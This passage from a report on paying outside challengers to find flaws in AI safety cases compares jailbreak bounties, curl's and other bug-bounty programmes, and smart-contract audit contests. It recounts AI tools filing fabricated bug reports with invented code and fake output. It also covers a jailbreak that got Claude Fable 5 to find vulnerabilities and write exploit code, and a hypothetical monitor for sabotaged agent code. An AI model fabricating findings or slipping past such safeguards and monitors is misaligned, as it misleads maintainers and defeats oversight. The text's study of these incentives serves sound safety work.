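The same post criticises the 50 percent rule as far too strict. A flaw can do great damage even if it appears in only one scenario, and a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need only one successful attempt. The author wants a much lower threshold or none at all, as well as public examples of accepted and rejected reports.

Arithmetic supports the author. If an attack works 2 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. An attack that falls far short of the threshold can therefore be very likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. With prompt injection, one attacker doesn't need to keep trying, because many agents can read the same malicious text. If 10,000 agents read it, an attack that works 2 percent of the time takes control of about 200 of them.

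OpenAI's rule is less rigid than the criticism suggests. The company states the 50 percent figure for prompt injection, not for every category. According to the post, the detailed rules also allow for attacks that work only sometimes if the result is serious and the researcher proves it wasn't a fluke.

One reason for a threshold is that rare failures take more work to check. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 2 percent of the time, the reviewer needs about 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance. A programme that accepted every rare failure would have to spend the same effort on false reports, unless participants submitted complete logs, which the DEF CON software supplied for them.

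Failed attempts also expose an attacker to detection. Anthropic explained in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and then to catch attackers by monitoring. An attacker who needs 100 attempts gives the monitors 100 chances to notice. This argument is strong for requests to a model that its developer watches closely, but much weaker for text placed on a website for other people's agents to read.

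Bounties for universal jailbreaks require a technique to be broad as well as reliable. Anthropic's reason is that an attacker often has to complete several steps to cause harm, and a broad technique is more likely to work for all of them. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. If so, paying for each one would resemble the $50 tier, with an endless supply of jailbreaks to pay for.

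### A narrow finding that took two models offline

The most consequential jailbreak report of 2026 would probably not have met the standard of a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newly released model, to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after government approval on June 26, and Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

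Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic considered the finding minor. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing models is a good test of whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything new. The government's researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

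The episode shows why it is difficult to define a deep flaw by its effect on a decision. The Amazon report changed a decision, and Anthropic argues that it shouldn't have. A bounty programme's reviewers can rate a flaw as trivial while a regulator with different standards treats it as a reason to stop the launch. In response to the report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

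Anthropic and several partners then drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). As Anthropic describes it, a reviewer scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the four scores determine a provisional level.

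Reviewers may raise that level but never lower it. They can raise it when a single output is serious enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. This partly answers the criticism of high bars, because breadth and reliability remain the usual test, with exceptions for rare, severe cases. If a developer tied payments to such a scale, though, challengers would have a reason to exaggerate severity and argue for an exception in every report, since reviewers could only raise the level.

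Another reason to raise a flaw's level is that nobody can fix it soon. OpenAI's safety bounty instead favours fixable flaws among the problems it doesn't list, because it asks for discrete remedies. This suits a product team that wants to close reports. In a safety case, it would favour misprints over the objection that the company tested the monitor under the wrong conditions, because answering that objection takes a new trial.

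### Choosing a bar for a safety claim

Jailbreak bounty programs rate a jailbreak mostly by how widely and how often it works. Neither is a general measure of how serious an objection to a safety case is, because the importance of a single counterexample depends on how the safety claim is worded.

In the invented AI agent case, the company claims that its monitor stops nearly all sabotaged code. One piece of sabotage that gets through is consistent with that claim, just as one bad answer was consistent with OLMo's 95 percent refusal rate. A developer could reasonably ask challengers for a pattern of failures and pay little or nothing for a single failure unless its consequences were severe.

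The company also claims that engineers can reverse any change within an hour. A single change that takes two days to reverse would disprove this, however rarely it happens. A rule that required a 50 percent success rate or 20 separate examples would reject this decisive objection. The developer could instead state next to each claim what evidence would count against it, and base the payment requirements on that. It would have to do this before challengers start work. At DEF CON, the judges changed the rules after half a day, and it took several conversations to win over one frustrated engineer.

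## Case reports: bug bounties swamped by weak reports

Operators of ordinary bug bounties have spent much of 2026 changing their rules to cope with weak reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

The fullest public record comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and online services use it, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

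curl's record is useful here because its maintainers sort incoming reports into three groups. Some describe a vulnerability, which an attacker could use to harm people. Others describe an ordinary bug, which is real but not a security problem. The rest are neither, and these are invalid reports. Ordinary bugs are the closest counterpart to trivial flaws, though the match is loose. A bug can be a serious nuisance to users, which a misprint in a safety case rarely is.

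### Paying by severity

curl started its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 with rewards of a few hundred dollars. By late 2024 it paid roughly $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, as Stenberg reports in *curl bug-bounty stats*. In the first five and a half years, 477 reports came in. The maintainers confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, or about 15 percent, and 92 as ordinary bugs. They rejected 311 and were still assessing one. They rated only three of the vulnerabilities high and none critical.

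Almost two thirds of the reports were invalid, but Stenberg didn't mind much at the time. Many came from people who had run a scanner and forwarded the output. Some complained that the curl website exposed information, although the whole site was public. The team usually dismissed such reports within minutes.

Severity weighting does little to discourage this kind of reporting. If a report takes ten minutes to produce and has a 2 percent chance of earning $500, reporting pays $60 an hour on average. The higher prizes also gave people a reason to exaggerate. In a talk that Brockmeier describes in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), Stenberg blamed the $10,000 top reward for reporters labelling everything critical. Researchers commonly rated a flaw several levels more severe than the curl team did, and settling the disagreement could take a lot of discussion.

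### Better-looking invalid reports

The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5 percent in 2025, mainly because many more bad reports arrived. The volume of reports more than doubled, while the team kept confirming about one vulnerability a month, nearly the same rate as before. The total number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 73 in October 2024 to 87 when the bounty ended in January 2026.

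These reports also took longer to reject. One morning in December 2023, a user reported a memory error in curl's code for WebSocket, a way of keeping a connection open. The report was well written and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, asked the reporter several questions, got invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. A report from May 2025 included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the function it described didn't exist and the output was fake.

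The curl team tried several remedies before it stopped paying for reports. It asked reporters to disclose their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat. HackerOne's reputation system and other settings weren't enough. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each submission, like the deposit in the earlier invented example, but he expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would deter some people with real findings.

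curl stopped paying on January 31, 2026. This saved the project no money, because an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty had been covering the rewards and giving curl an extra 20 percent on top. What the maintainers wanted back was their time.

It was already doubtful that money alone had caused the problem. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those for Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports they received had stayed flat or declined slightly over the same four quarters. A member of the audience at Stenberg's talk said that reports to a project that had never paid for them had risen by 600 percent. Stenberg still suspected that payment was a large part of the cause, but didn't know why curl had suffered more than others.

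### What happened after payment ended

The effect of ending the bounty was hard to judge in the first weeks. On February 4, Stenberg wrote that it might not make much difference. By later that month, reports had dropped substantially, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a code-hosting site, and some reporters may not have followed. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

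Reports then arrived at about double the 2025 rate. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to 15 or 16 percent, even though almost every report now involved AI. Ordinary bugs became much more common, making up about 43 percent of reports earlier in 2026, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
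|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024, paid | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2025, paid | under 5% | – | – |
| 2026 before the Anthropic batch, mostly unpaid | 15–16% | about 43% | about 42% (remainder) |
| Anthropic batch, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The percentages don't show that reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. At the new rate, every 200 reports would include roughly 30 vulnerabilities, 86 ordinary bugs and 84 reports that were neither. If ordinary bugs had the same share in 2025 as in earlier years, the 100 reports that arrived over the same length of time in 2025 would include fewer than five vulnerabilities, 19 bugs and at least 76 invalid reports. These are rough estimates from averages over different months, but they suggest that the number of invalid reports hardly changed while the number of ordinary bugs more than quadrupled.

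This is consistent with Stenberg's statement that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since spring. An invalid report can be an honest mistake, such as a complaint about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. The remainder may also include duplicates, which became common as several people ran similar AI tools on the same code.

Ending payment can't fully explain the better reports, because AI tools improved at the same time. In an informal poll, Stenberg heard of the same trend from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, and it's very unlikely that all of them stopped paying for reports that spring. Better tools probably explain most of the increase in real findings, since it's hard to see how removing a reward would have produced them.

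The argument that ending payment helped is stronger for fabricated reports. In autumn 2026, Google still offered rewards through its open-source programme and still complained that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. If better tools alone had eliminated fabricated reports, they should have disappeared at Google too. But Google may reject many reports that curl would file as ordinary bugs, so its complaint and Stenberg's good news could be about similar reports.

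A safety case might not attract as many unpaid challengers as curl does. curl is famous, its code is public, and researchers who find vulnerabilities get public credit even if they aren't paid. AI companies also search the code for free. A developer who stopped paying for objections to a long, mostly confidential argument about a monitor could easily receive none. Ending payment therefore makes more sense for a developer who knows that capable people will look for flaws anyway.

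### Forty-five findings from Anthropic

In late October 2026, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding security flaws in important open-source software. An automated email arrived on November 5 with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated one medium and 44 low, and it listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

The curl team confirmed five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

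These reports carried no bounty, which shows that people and programs can send a flood of trivial flaws without being paid per flaw. Stenberg found that the reports were mostly accurate but classified far too many flaws as vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks both AI tools and human reporters are bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities. Many findings concerned conditions that no user had ever encountered. The batch nevertheless gave the team 41 real problems to fix, 11 of which were unresolved when Stenberg wrote about it. If the findings stay this trivial, curl may leave the service.

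Anthropic marked 44 of the 45 findings low severity, whereas Stenberg had complained that paid reporters marked everything critical. A company's automated service and a crowd of individuals differ in many ways, but this contrast fits the idea that paying more for severe flaws encourages reporters to overstate severity. Modest labels also let maintainers leave low-rated findings for later with less fear of missing an emergency.

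### The serious flaw from the same scanner

On September 15, before curl joined the service, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to report one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. It affected uploads over HTTP/2, a common protocol for web traffic. A malicious server could cut off an upload in a way that left curl using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, under the right conditions, make curl run the attacker's code.

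Those conditions were demanding. For example, the upload had to be about 135 kilobytes, and the attacker had only around 23 bytes to work with. A crash was the most likely outcome. The team therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical, but it was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six. It was a deep flaw in the sense that matters for safety cases because it changed a decision.

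Anthropic's model Mythos had already analysed 178,000 lines of curl's code in the spring and found only one vulnerability, of low severity (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Unless the HTTP/2 flaw was introduced later, this careful search missed it and another found it four months afterwards.

A rule that judges sources by their accuracy could easily have blocked this scanner. Only 11 percent of the November findings were vulnerabilities, well below the 74 percent threshold that worked best in the model by Laszka and colleagues, although 91 percent described a real problem, which is well above it. If the batch of 45 had arrived first and curl had blocked the scanner because of it, the serious flaw might have stayed hidden until someone else found it.

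A developer who receives dozens of trivial objections from one challenger can limit the attention those objections get without ignoring the challenger. The developer could ask for the small points in a single list, answer that list once a month, and keep a separate, urgent route for anything the challenger believes would change a main claim. This works only if challengers don't send everything by the urgent route, so misusing it would need a penalty.

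### A higher bar and a public queue

curl has responded to trivial findings by gradually raising the standard for a low-severity vulnerability. AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. If no real application is likely to use the combination, the team now tends to treat the problem as an ordinary bug. Some of the 36 findings it downgraded in November might have counted as vulnerabilities a few years ago, so the scanner's low score partly reflects the stricter standard.

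The change also reduces the credit available for trivial findings. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue, and a detailed notice that other organisations may have to act on. Researchers can boast about a CVE in curl, so it remained a reward after the payments ended. The team can't just stop issuing CVEs for low-severity flaws, because a reporter could appeal and another authority would issue one instead.

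Since October 26, 2026, curl has also required researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, while high and critical ones stay private. The maintainers rate each public report as low, medium or not a vulnerability, and anyone can ask them to reconsider. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share the work and spot related mistakes before a fix goes out.

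Attackers can read the queue too, which gives them slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. A researcher might also post a serious flaw there by mistake, but Stenberg considers that risk small because researchers almost never understate their findings. Over the past few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90 percent of submissions below high severity.

Handling objections in public would also make it harder for a developer with a deadline to relabel difficult objections as acceptable risks, because outsiders could contest the decision. The developer would have to withhold objections that describe how to defeat a safeguard, but those about misprints or understaffed rosters seldom need secrecy.

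The maintainers also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. By May, reports had been arriving more than once a day and taking up almost all of Stenberg's working time. During the pause, the team returned to features and documentation it had neglected. When the month ended, the team knew of no attack resulting from the pause, although Stenberg said it was too early to be sure. A company preparing to launch an AI agent could also stop taking reports for a month, but it shouldn't launch the agent during that month.

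### Apple's cap on open reports

In June 2026, Apple capped the number of new reports a researcher can have open at once and introduced a 30-day cool-off period. Apple confirmed both measures to the Financial Times, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. It cited the growing volume of AI-generated submissions across the industry and said researchers could easily request a higher limit.

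The newspaper learned of the cap from Bynario, a security start-up with seven employees. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. It had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 when the cap stopped it. One of the findings it couldn't submit was a way for an attacker to gain unrestricted access to a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) values that exploit at $200,000.

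Apple contacted Bynario and began to review its findings only after the newspaper's reporting. Researchers limited by the cap could ask for a larger quota, but this case, the best-known one, suggests that option may not be enough to get an important report reviewed.

A cap on open reports also makes the rate at which researchers can file depend on how fast the company closes reports. The most a researcher can file per day, on average, is the cap divided by the number of days it takes to close a report. Apple aims to resolve most reports within 90 days. If the cap were five and each report took the full 90 days, a researcher could file about 20 a year and would need more than two years to submit 50 findings. Faster review would let researchers file more often, while a growing backlog would slow everyone down, including the people with the most serious findings.

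In the earlier invented example, a cap on reports of every kind worked well because the challenger could save one for a deep flaw. But Bynario had already used up the allowed reports before finding a deep flaw. A developer could avoid this problem by letting challengers withdraw a minor report to make room for a major one.

Under its bounty guidelines, Apple may stop processing reports for 180 days from someone who repeatedly sends ineligible ones, and it may permanently remove anyone with more than two of these pauses. Theoretical problems and unvalidated AI findings both count as ineligible. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* also let it immediately remove someone for a high-volume pattern of false claims. These penalties target invalid reports, but the cap on open reports also affects accurate researchers.

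Apple sensibly exempts some reports from the 180-day pause. It plants markers called Target Flags in its software, which researchers can capture only by breaking through a particular defence, and it will still process a paused researcher's report if the report captures the relevant flag. The developer in the invented AI agent case could similarly accept any report in which a harmless test change gets past the monitor, even from a challenger who has reached the cap. But no flag could prove that the developer tested the monitor under unrealistic conditions.

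Apple may pay $1,000 even for a low-impact flaw if it decides to fix it as a precaution. That is far less than its top reward of $2 million, but still a good return on a few minutes with an AI tool.

### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub dealt more directly with trivial flaws. In May 2026, it announced in *Raising the bar* that it would require reports to include a working demonstration of real security impact. If a report without significant impact still leads to a fix in the code or documentation, GitHub now acknowledges the researcher with branded merchandise instead of money.

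In July, GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) announced that the programme would split into a public tier and a better-paid tier for invited researchers. The new rates apply to reports submitted on or after July 27.

| Severity | Public tier | Invited tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Invited researchers also get faster answers and work more closely with GitHub's engineers. That may help as much as the money, as access to the code did in the earlier invented example.

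Researchers can get an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A critical finding counts as much as seven low ones towards an invitation, although the public tier pays 40 times as much for it as for a single low finding. Seven low findings earn only $1,750 directly, but they also raise the reward for the researcher's next high-severity finding from $5,000 to $20,000. GitHub says researchers should earn more by submitting better reports rather than more of them, but inviting researchers for seven low findings works against that aim. For a safety case, a developer could admit challengers for one deep objection or a good trial review, and not count trivial flaws.

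The public tier also sets a minimum HackerOne score. GitHub says researchers below it get up to four initial submissions while they build a record. Researchers can satisfy this kind of rule with accurate but minor findings, so GitHub depends on its pay rates to discourage those findings.

### Google's pause

Google tightened the rules of its open-source programme twice in 2026. In March it reported a massive surge in AI-generated reports and described two problems with them (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). Some reports contained invented accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that had little effect on security or were in code that could never run.

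The first kind is plainly invalid, but the second, a mistake in code that never runs, is harder to classify. It has no effect today, so a strict reviewer would call it invalid, but an engineer may still want to remove it in case someone later connects that code to the rest of the program. Paying for such mistakes would create nearly endless work for both sides.

Google dropped rewards for certain vulnerabilities in its less important projects and began to demand stronger evidence for some reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). That evidence can be a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, an automated system that feeds programs unexpected input until they fail. Requiring a reproduction filters out invented flaws well because the program has to actually fail, but it is less effective against trivial flaws because a harmless mistake can also make a program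 crash.

Google paused reports of product flaws on October 1. It publicly blamed a significant rise in automated submissions and said the vast majority weren't valid. The March rules had evidently not reduced the load enough, though they may have kept it from growing faster. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, the systems through which code reaches its users. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

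Other programmes have also paused. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty in April because of a massive increase in low-quality reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped accepting submissions because of a problem that would remain even if every report were valid. It had spent 80 percent of its payouts on finding flaws and 20 percent on repairs, and HackerOne said AI was upsetting the balance between discovering flaws and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

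Markovic notes that Google now directs some researchers to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for repairs suits trivial flaws, because the maintainer has little to do except check the finished correction. It suits deep flaws in a safety case much less, because a challenger may lack the staff, access or money to run a new trial.

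## Audit records: contest prize pools and auditors paid from recoveries

An ordinary bug bounty pays for each flaw separately, so a company's bill grows with every report it accepts. In an audit contest, the company sets a fixed prize pool in advance. Many auditors search the same code for a few weeks and share the pool according to what they found. Contests became popular for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain without a person approving each transaction. Money paid for a trivial flaw can come out of other auditors' shares, which gives them a reason to dispute each other's weak reports.

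Two contest platforms, Code4rena and Sherlock, published their payment rules in unusual detail.

### Weights and the discount for duplicates

Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the formula. If *n* auditors report the same flaw, each receives this many shares of the pool:

High severity: 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

Medium severity: 3 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

Sherlock used weights of 5 and 1 and a milder discount factor of 0.9. Under either formula, auditors who find the same flaw split its shares, and each additional report also shrinks the total they split.

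| Auditors reporting the flaw | Code4rena, high | Code4rena, medium | Sherlock, high | Sherlock, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 1.28 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

On Code4rena, a medium-severity flaw that only one person finds pays that person more than a high-severity flaw pays each of three finders. Flaws that many people find were probably easy to find, so the discount for duplicates rewards harder searching without anyone having to measure difficulty.

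It can also make an obvious, serious flaw hardly worth reporting. In one of Code4rena's sample calculations, the only finder of one high-severity flaw earns $4,799. Nineteen people report another high-severity flaw, and those with full credit get $17 each, apart from a small bonus for the best write-up. An auditor who expects many others to report the same flaw may not bother to write it up. If everyone reasons this way, nobody reports it. The risk is probably small in a contest with a hundred auditors but larger for a safety case, which might attract only five challengers.

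### A $50,000 pool

Code4rena's *Historical info* shows every payment in a contest for a project called Numoen. The pool was $50,000, of which $42,500 was for high and medium flaws, $5,000 for low-severity reports and $2,500 for suggestions for reducing transaction fees. The discount factor was still 0.9. Whoever wrote the best report on each flaw got 30 percent more shares, so a high-severity flaw's only finder received 13 shares instead of 10.

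| Flaws | Finders of each | Shares for each | Paid for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high | 1 | 13.00 | $17,616 |
| Two medium | 1 | 3.90 | $5,285 |
| Two medium | 2 | 3.11 | $4,207 |
| One medium | 3 | 2.27 | $3,073 |
| One medium | 5 | 2.09 | $2,827 |

The flaws counted for 31.36 shares in total, which made each share worth $1,355. One auditor found the high-severity flaw and two of the medium ones, and received $25,278, or 59 percent of the main pool.

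Nine people shared the $5,000 for low-severity reports. The best report earned $1,296 and the next three $997 each. Four of the five auditors who found the most common medium-severity flaw earned $533 each for it. A good collection of minor points could therefore pay better than a medium-severity flaw that several others had noticed. But the platform had set aside a fixed 10 percent of the money for minor points, so reporting more of them couldn't raise the total paid for them.

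### Pay for low-severity reports

Code4rena later tightened this cap. Each auditor had to put all low-severity findings into one report, and only the top three reports earned anything. Those three reports shared 4 percent of the prize pool, according to Zellic, the security company that owns Code4rena.

The more important change affected contests in which nobody found a serious flaw. Before 2025, Code4rena often gave the main pool in these contests to auditors who filed low-severity reports. In its sample calculation, 18 reports share about $52,500, and the top three receive 74 percent. Trivial flaws therefore paid best when the code was sound. An auditor who suspected after two days that the code had no serious flaws had good reason to spend the rest of the contest looking for misprints.

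Under the later rule that Zellic describes, the client gets the 96 percent back if nobody finds a high or medium flaw. This stops rewarding misprints, but it also leaves careful, fruitless searches unpaid. It also gives the client a strong financial reason to want low severity ratings. If a $50,000 contest turns up a single medium flaw and the judge downgrades it to low, the client saves $48,000. Code4rena used independent judges, but clients could comment on the ratings. A developer who rated objections to its own safety case under a similar rule would have the same incentive, with no independent judge to decide the ratings.

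Sherlock paid nothing for low-severity findings. Its *Criteria for Issue Validity* lists 22 categories that normally don't count, such as small savings in transaction fees and wrong values in activity logs, so judges don't have to assess each such finding from scratch. A developer could exclude misprints and formatting in the same way, although no one can list every kind of trivial flaw in advance.

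Another approach is to collect the easy findings first. Code4rena used to devote the first hour of each contest to automated tools, then publish the best tool's report and refuse to pay for anything in it. It later ran Zellic's AI auditor on the code and treated the tool's findings as already known. A developer could have an AI critic review its safety case, publish the resulting list to challengers, and pay only for flaws the critic missed. This would cost little and would work better as AI critics improve. But the list would have to be specific, because a vague entry such as "the tests may be unrealistic" could let the developer refuse payment for almost any deep flaw.

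### Splitting a flaw and duplicating an auditor

Both platforms group reports by root cause. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, two reports describe the same flaw if one reasonable fix would stop both. Several reports of one flaw from the same auditor count as one. Judges score the group by the worst consequence anyone has demonstrated, so an auditor who traces a minor symptom to a serious cause gets paid for the serious cause.

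In the invented case of the AI agent, hiring a second on-call engineer would resolve the objections about nights and weekends, so they would count as one flaw. The test is less helpful for broad doubts, because a developer could claim that "better testing" would resolve a dozen separate objections to its evidence and pay for only one.

Sherlock grouped reports more broadly. It could treat the same logical mistake in different programs as one flaw, even though each program needed its own fix, but judges could separate reports when the code, consequences or fixes differed.

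An auditor can also open a second account and report the same flaw twice. The discount is meant to prevent this, and it does when nobody else has found the flaw, because two reports earn a total of 8.5 shares and a single report earns 10. But when two auditors have found the same flaw, each expects 4.25 shares. If one of them reports it again from another account, each of the three reports earns 2.41 shares. The auditor with two accounts then collects 4.82 shares, a gain of 13 percent, while the other auditor loses 43 percent. An auditor writing for Electisec wondered about this during a contest, and *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an analysis showing that an auditor earns more with two accounts than with one when others have found the same flaw.

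The fix is to know who the auditors are. Code4rena let people who had verified their identity submit more reports, which made extra anonymous accounts less useful. A developer that works with a small group of named challengers hardly has this problem.

### Penalties for weak claims

Sherlock once charged auditors for each invalid report, much like the deduction that worked best in the model by Laszka and colleagues. Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria* explains the two conditions that later replaced the charge. An auditor needed at least two valid reports, and at least 20 percent of their reports had to be valid, counting contests from July 2023 onwards. Sherlock withheld payment from anyone who fell short and paid them in full once they met both conditions. It said it was receiving hundreds of invalid reports in every contest.

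A 20 percent threshold is lenient because it allows four invalid reports for each valid one. But Sherlock accepted only flaws of medium or high severity as valid, so a trivial flaw presumably hurt an auditor's record as much as an invented one, which closes the gap the model left for trivial flaws.

Code4rena only partly discouraged auditors from inflating the severity of their reports. Its *Signal metrics* describes an accuracy score based on how many of an auditor's high and medium reports were valid. The score determined how many reports the auditor could file in each contest, from one for an unverified newcomer to an unlimited number for a verified auditor with a score of at least 0.4. If a judge downgraded a report to low severity, Code4rena left it out of the calculation. The company said this discouraged inflation, but that is true only compared with counting such reports as successes,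 and counting them as failures would be a stronger deterrent.

Under other rules, a judge could punish exaggeration by refusing to pay for a report with a clearly inflated severity, or by lowering the grade of an auditor who presented minor findings as serious ones. Yet Code4rena also cut payments to auditors who proved a flaw without demonstrating its worst consequence. Auditors therefore had reason to claim a high severity, but not an absurdly high one. Sherlock penalized modest claims less, because it paid everyone whose report qualified as a duplicate at the highest severity that anyone in the group had identified.

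In its main type of contest, Code4rena also required auditors to submit a working demonstration with each high- or medium-severity report, unless their accuracy score was at least 0.4. The exemption rewards good judgement at little expense. Few objections to safety cases can be demonstrated this way, so a developer could instead ask newcomers for more supporting evidence than it asks of challengers with a good record.

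### Valid reports and disputed ratings

In 2025, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) held a four-week contest on Sherlock in which auditors competed for $2 million by reviewing Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain. According to *SPECA* (2026), they submitted 366 reports, of which 101 (27.6 percent) were valid. The severity scale included a level for improvements without direct security impact, so some of the valid reports may have been trivial.

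The contest covered 11 separate programs that run the network, and *SPECA* gives examples of one insight leading to several findings. Once somebody noticed that one program lacked a certain check, it was worth looking for the same omission in the others. This resembles splitting, but such findings would rightly count as separate under Code4rena's test, because each team had to correct its own code and no single fix would remove them all.

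Fusaka's severity levels depended on how much of the network a flaw could affect: more than 5 percent for medium, 33 percent for high and 50 percent for critical. Sherlock ordinarily uses financial thresholds. A flaw can be high severity if users could directly lose more than 1 percent of their money and more than $10, and medium if the loss is over 0.01 percent and $10 but depends on particular conditions. Sherlock still calls the subject complex and subjective and doesn't treat past decisions as binding.

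Auditors and clients had 48 hours to question ratings on Code4rena. According to Rao's *How does competition escalation work?*, the rival platform Cantina can deduct $100 from a researcher's future winnings for an invalid challenge to a judge's decision. Code4rena and Sherlock published their dispute procedures but not how often judges changed a rating, so it's hard to know how often severity inflation succeeded.

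Total counts are even less informative. API Evangelist's *Code4rena* credits the platform with 26,898 findings, 1,607 of them high severity, in more than 512 audits. That is about three high-severity findings per audit, but the profile doesn't define a finding. Zellic warns that some platforms count 20 reports of one vulnerability as 20 high-severity findings when they advertise. In that case, the seller of the review inflates the count to make the review look thorough. A developer that publishes the number of objections its safety case has survived would be tempted to do the same.

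In *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024), Consensys Diligence examined about three years of Code4rena's records to see how many auditors a contest needs. For each contest, it calculated the smallest group of auditors who together had found every recorded flaw. The number of auditors credited with findings nearly doubled over the period, but the size of that group stayed about the same. Removing the most skilled auditors hurt the results most, although the others still made useful findings.

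This suggests that a few good people could replace most of the crowd, but nobody knows who they will be until the contest ends. Consensys Diligence also has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells conventional audits. The calculation covers only flaws that somebody found, so it can't show whether larger crowds missed fewer. The data often left out who submitted low-severity findings, which the company considered an advantage because anyone can easily come up with a unique trivial one. A discount for duplicates can't stop defeater inflation without a severity rating, because an obscure misprint is as unique as a deep flaw.

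Conventional audits also produce many trivial findings, even though audit firms usually charge for their time. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) compared several firms' reports and removed 66 relatively trivial findings by ChainSecurity and 168 by ConsenSys Diligence. A long report may look like better value to a client, however the fee is set.

### The end of both contests

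Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it was closing but would finish the contests in progress (BlockBeats, *Code4rena has announced its shutdown*, 2026). The security company Immunefi took over its clients and researchers.

Sherlock is still in business but seems to be abandoning contests. In August 2026 it launched Audit Engine, which combines AI auditors with human researchers, and said this would run alongside contests. By October, its documentation listed contests as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine. The first large review had more than 200 participants and AI systems. An AI judge sorts their findings and keeps an "Invalid but Interesting" category for useful analysis that doesn't prove a flaw. That category would suit safety cases well, because a challenger may raise a sensible doubt that later evidence removes.

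Cheaper AI auditing could make a contest poor value even if its rules perfectly separated deep flaws from trivial ones, so these changes don't show that the payment formulas failed.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

Contest judges have to decide what a flaw is worth, but auditors of Medicare claims can take the amount from the bill. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Private firms called recovery audit contractors check claims that Medicare has already paid and earn a percentage of the improper payments they identify, including underpayments. The programme ran as a trial in a few states from 2005 to 2008, then went nationwide because Congress had decided to make it permanent. The first national contracts set fees of 9 to 12.5 percent.

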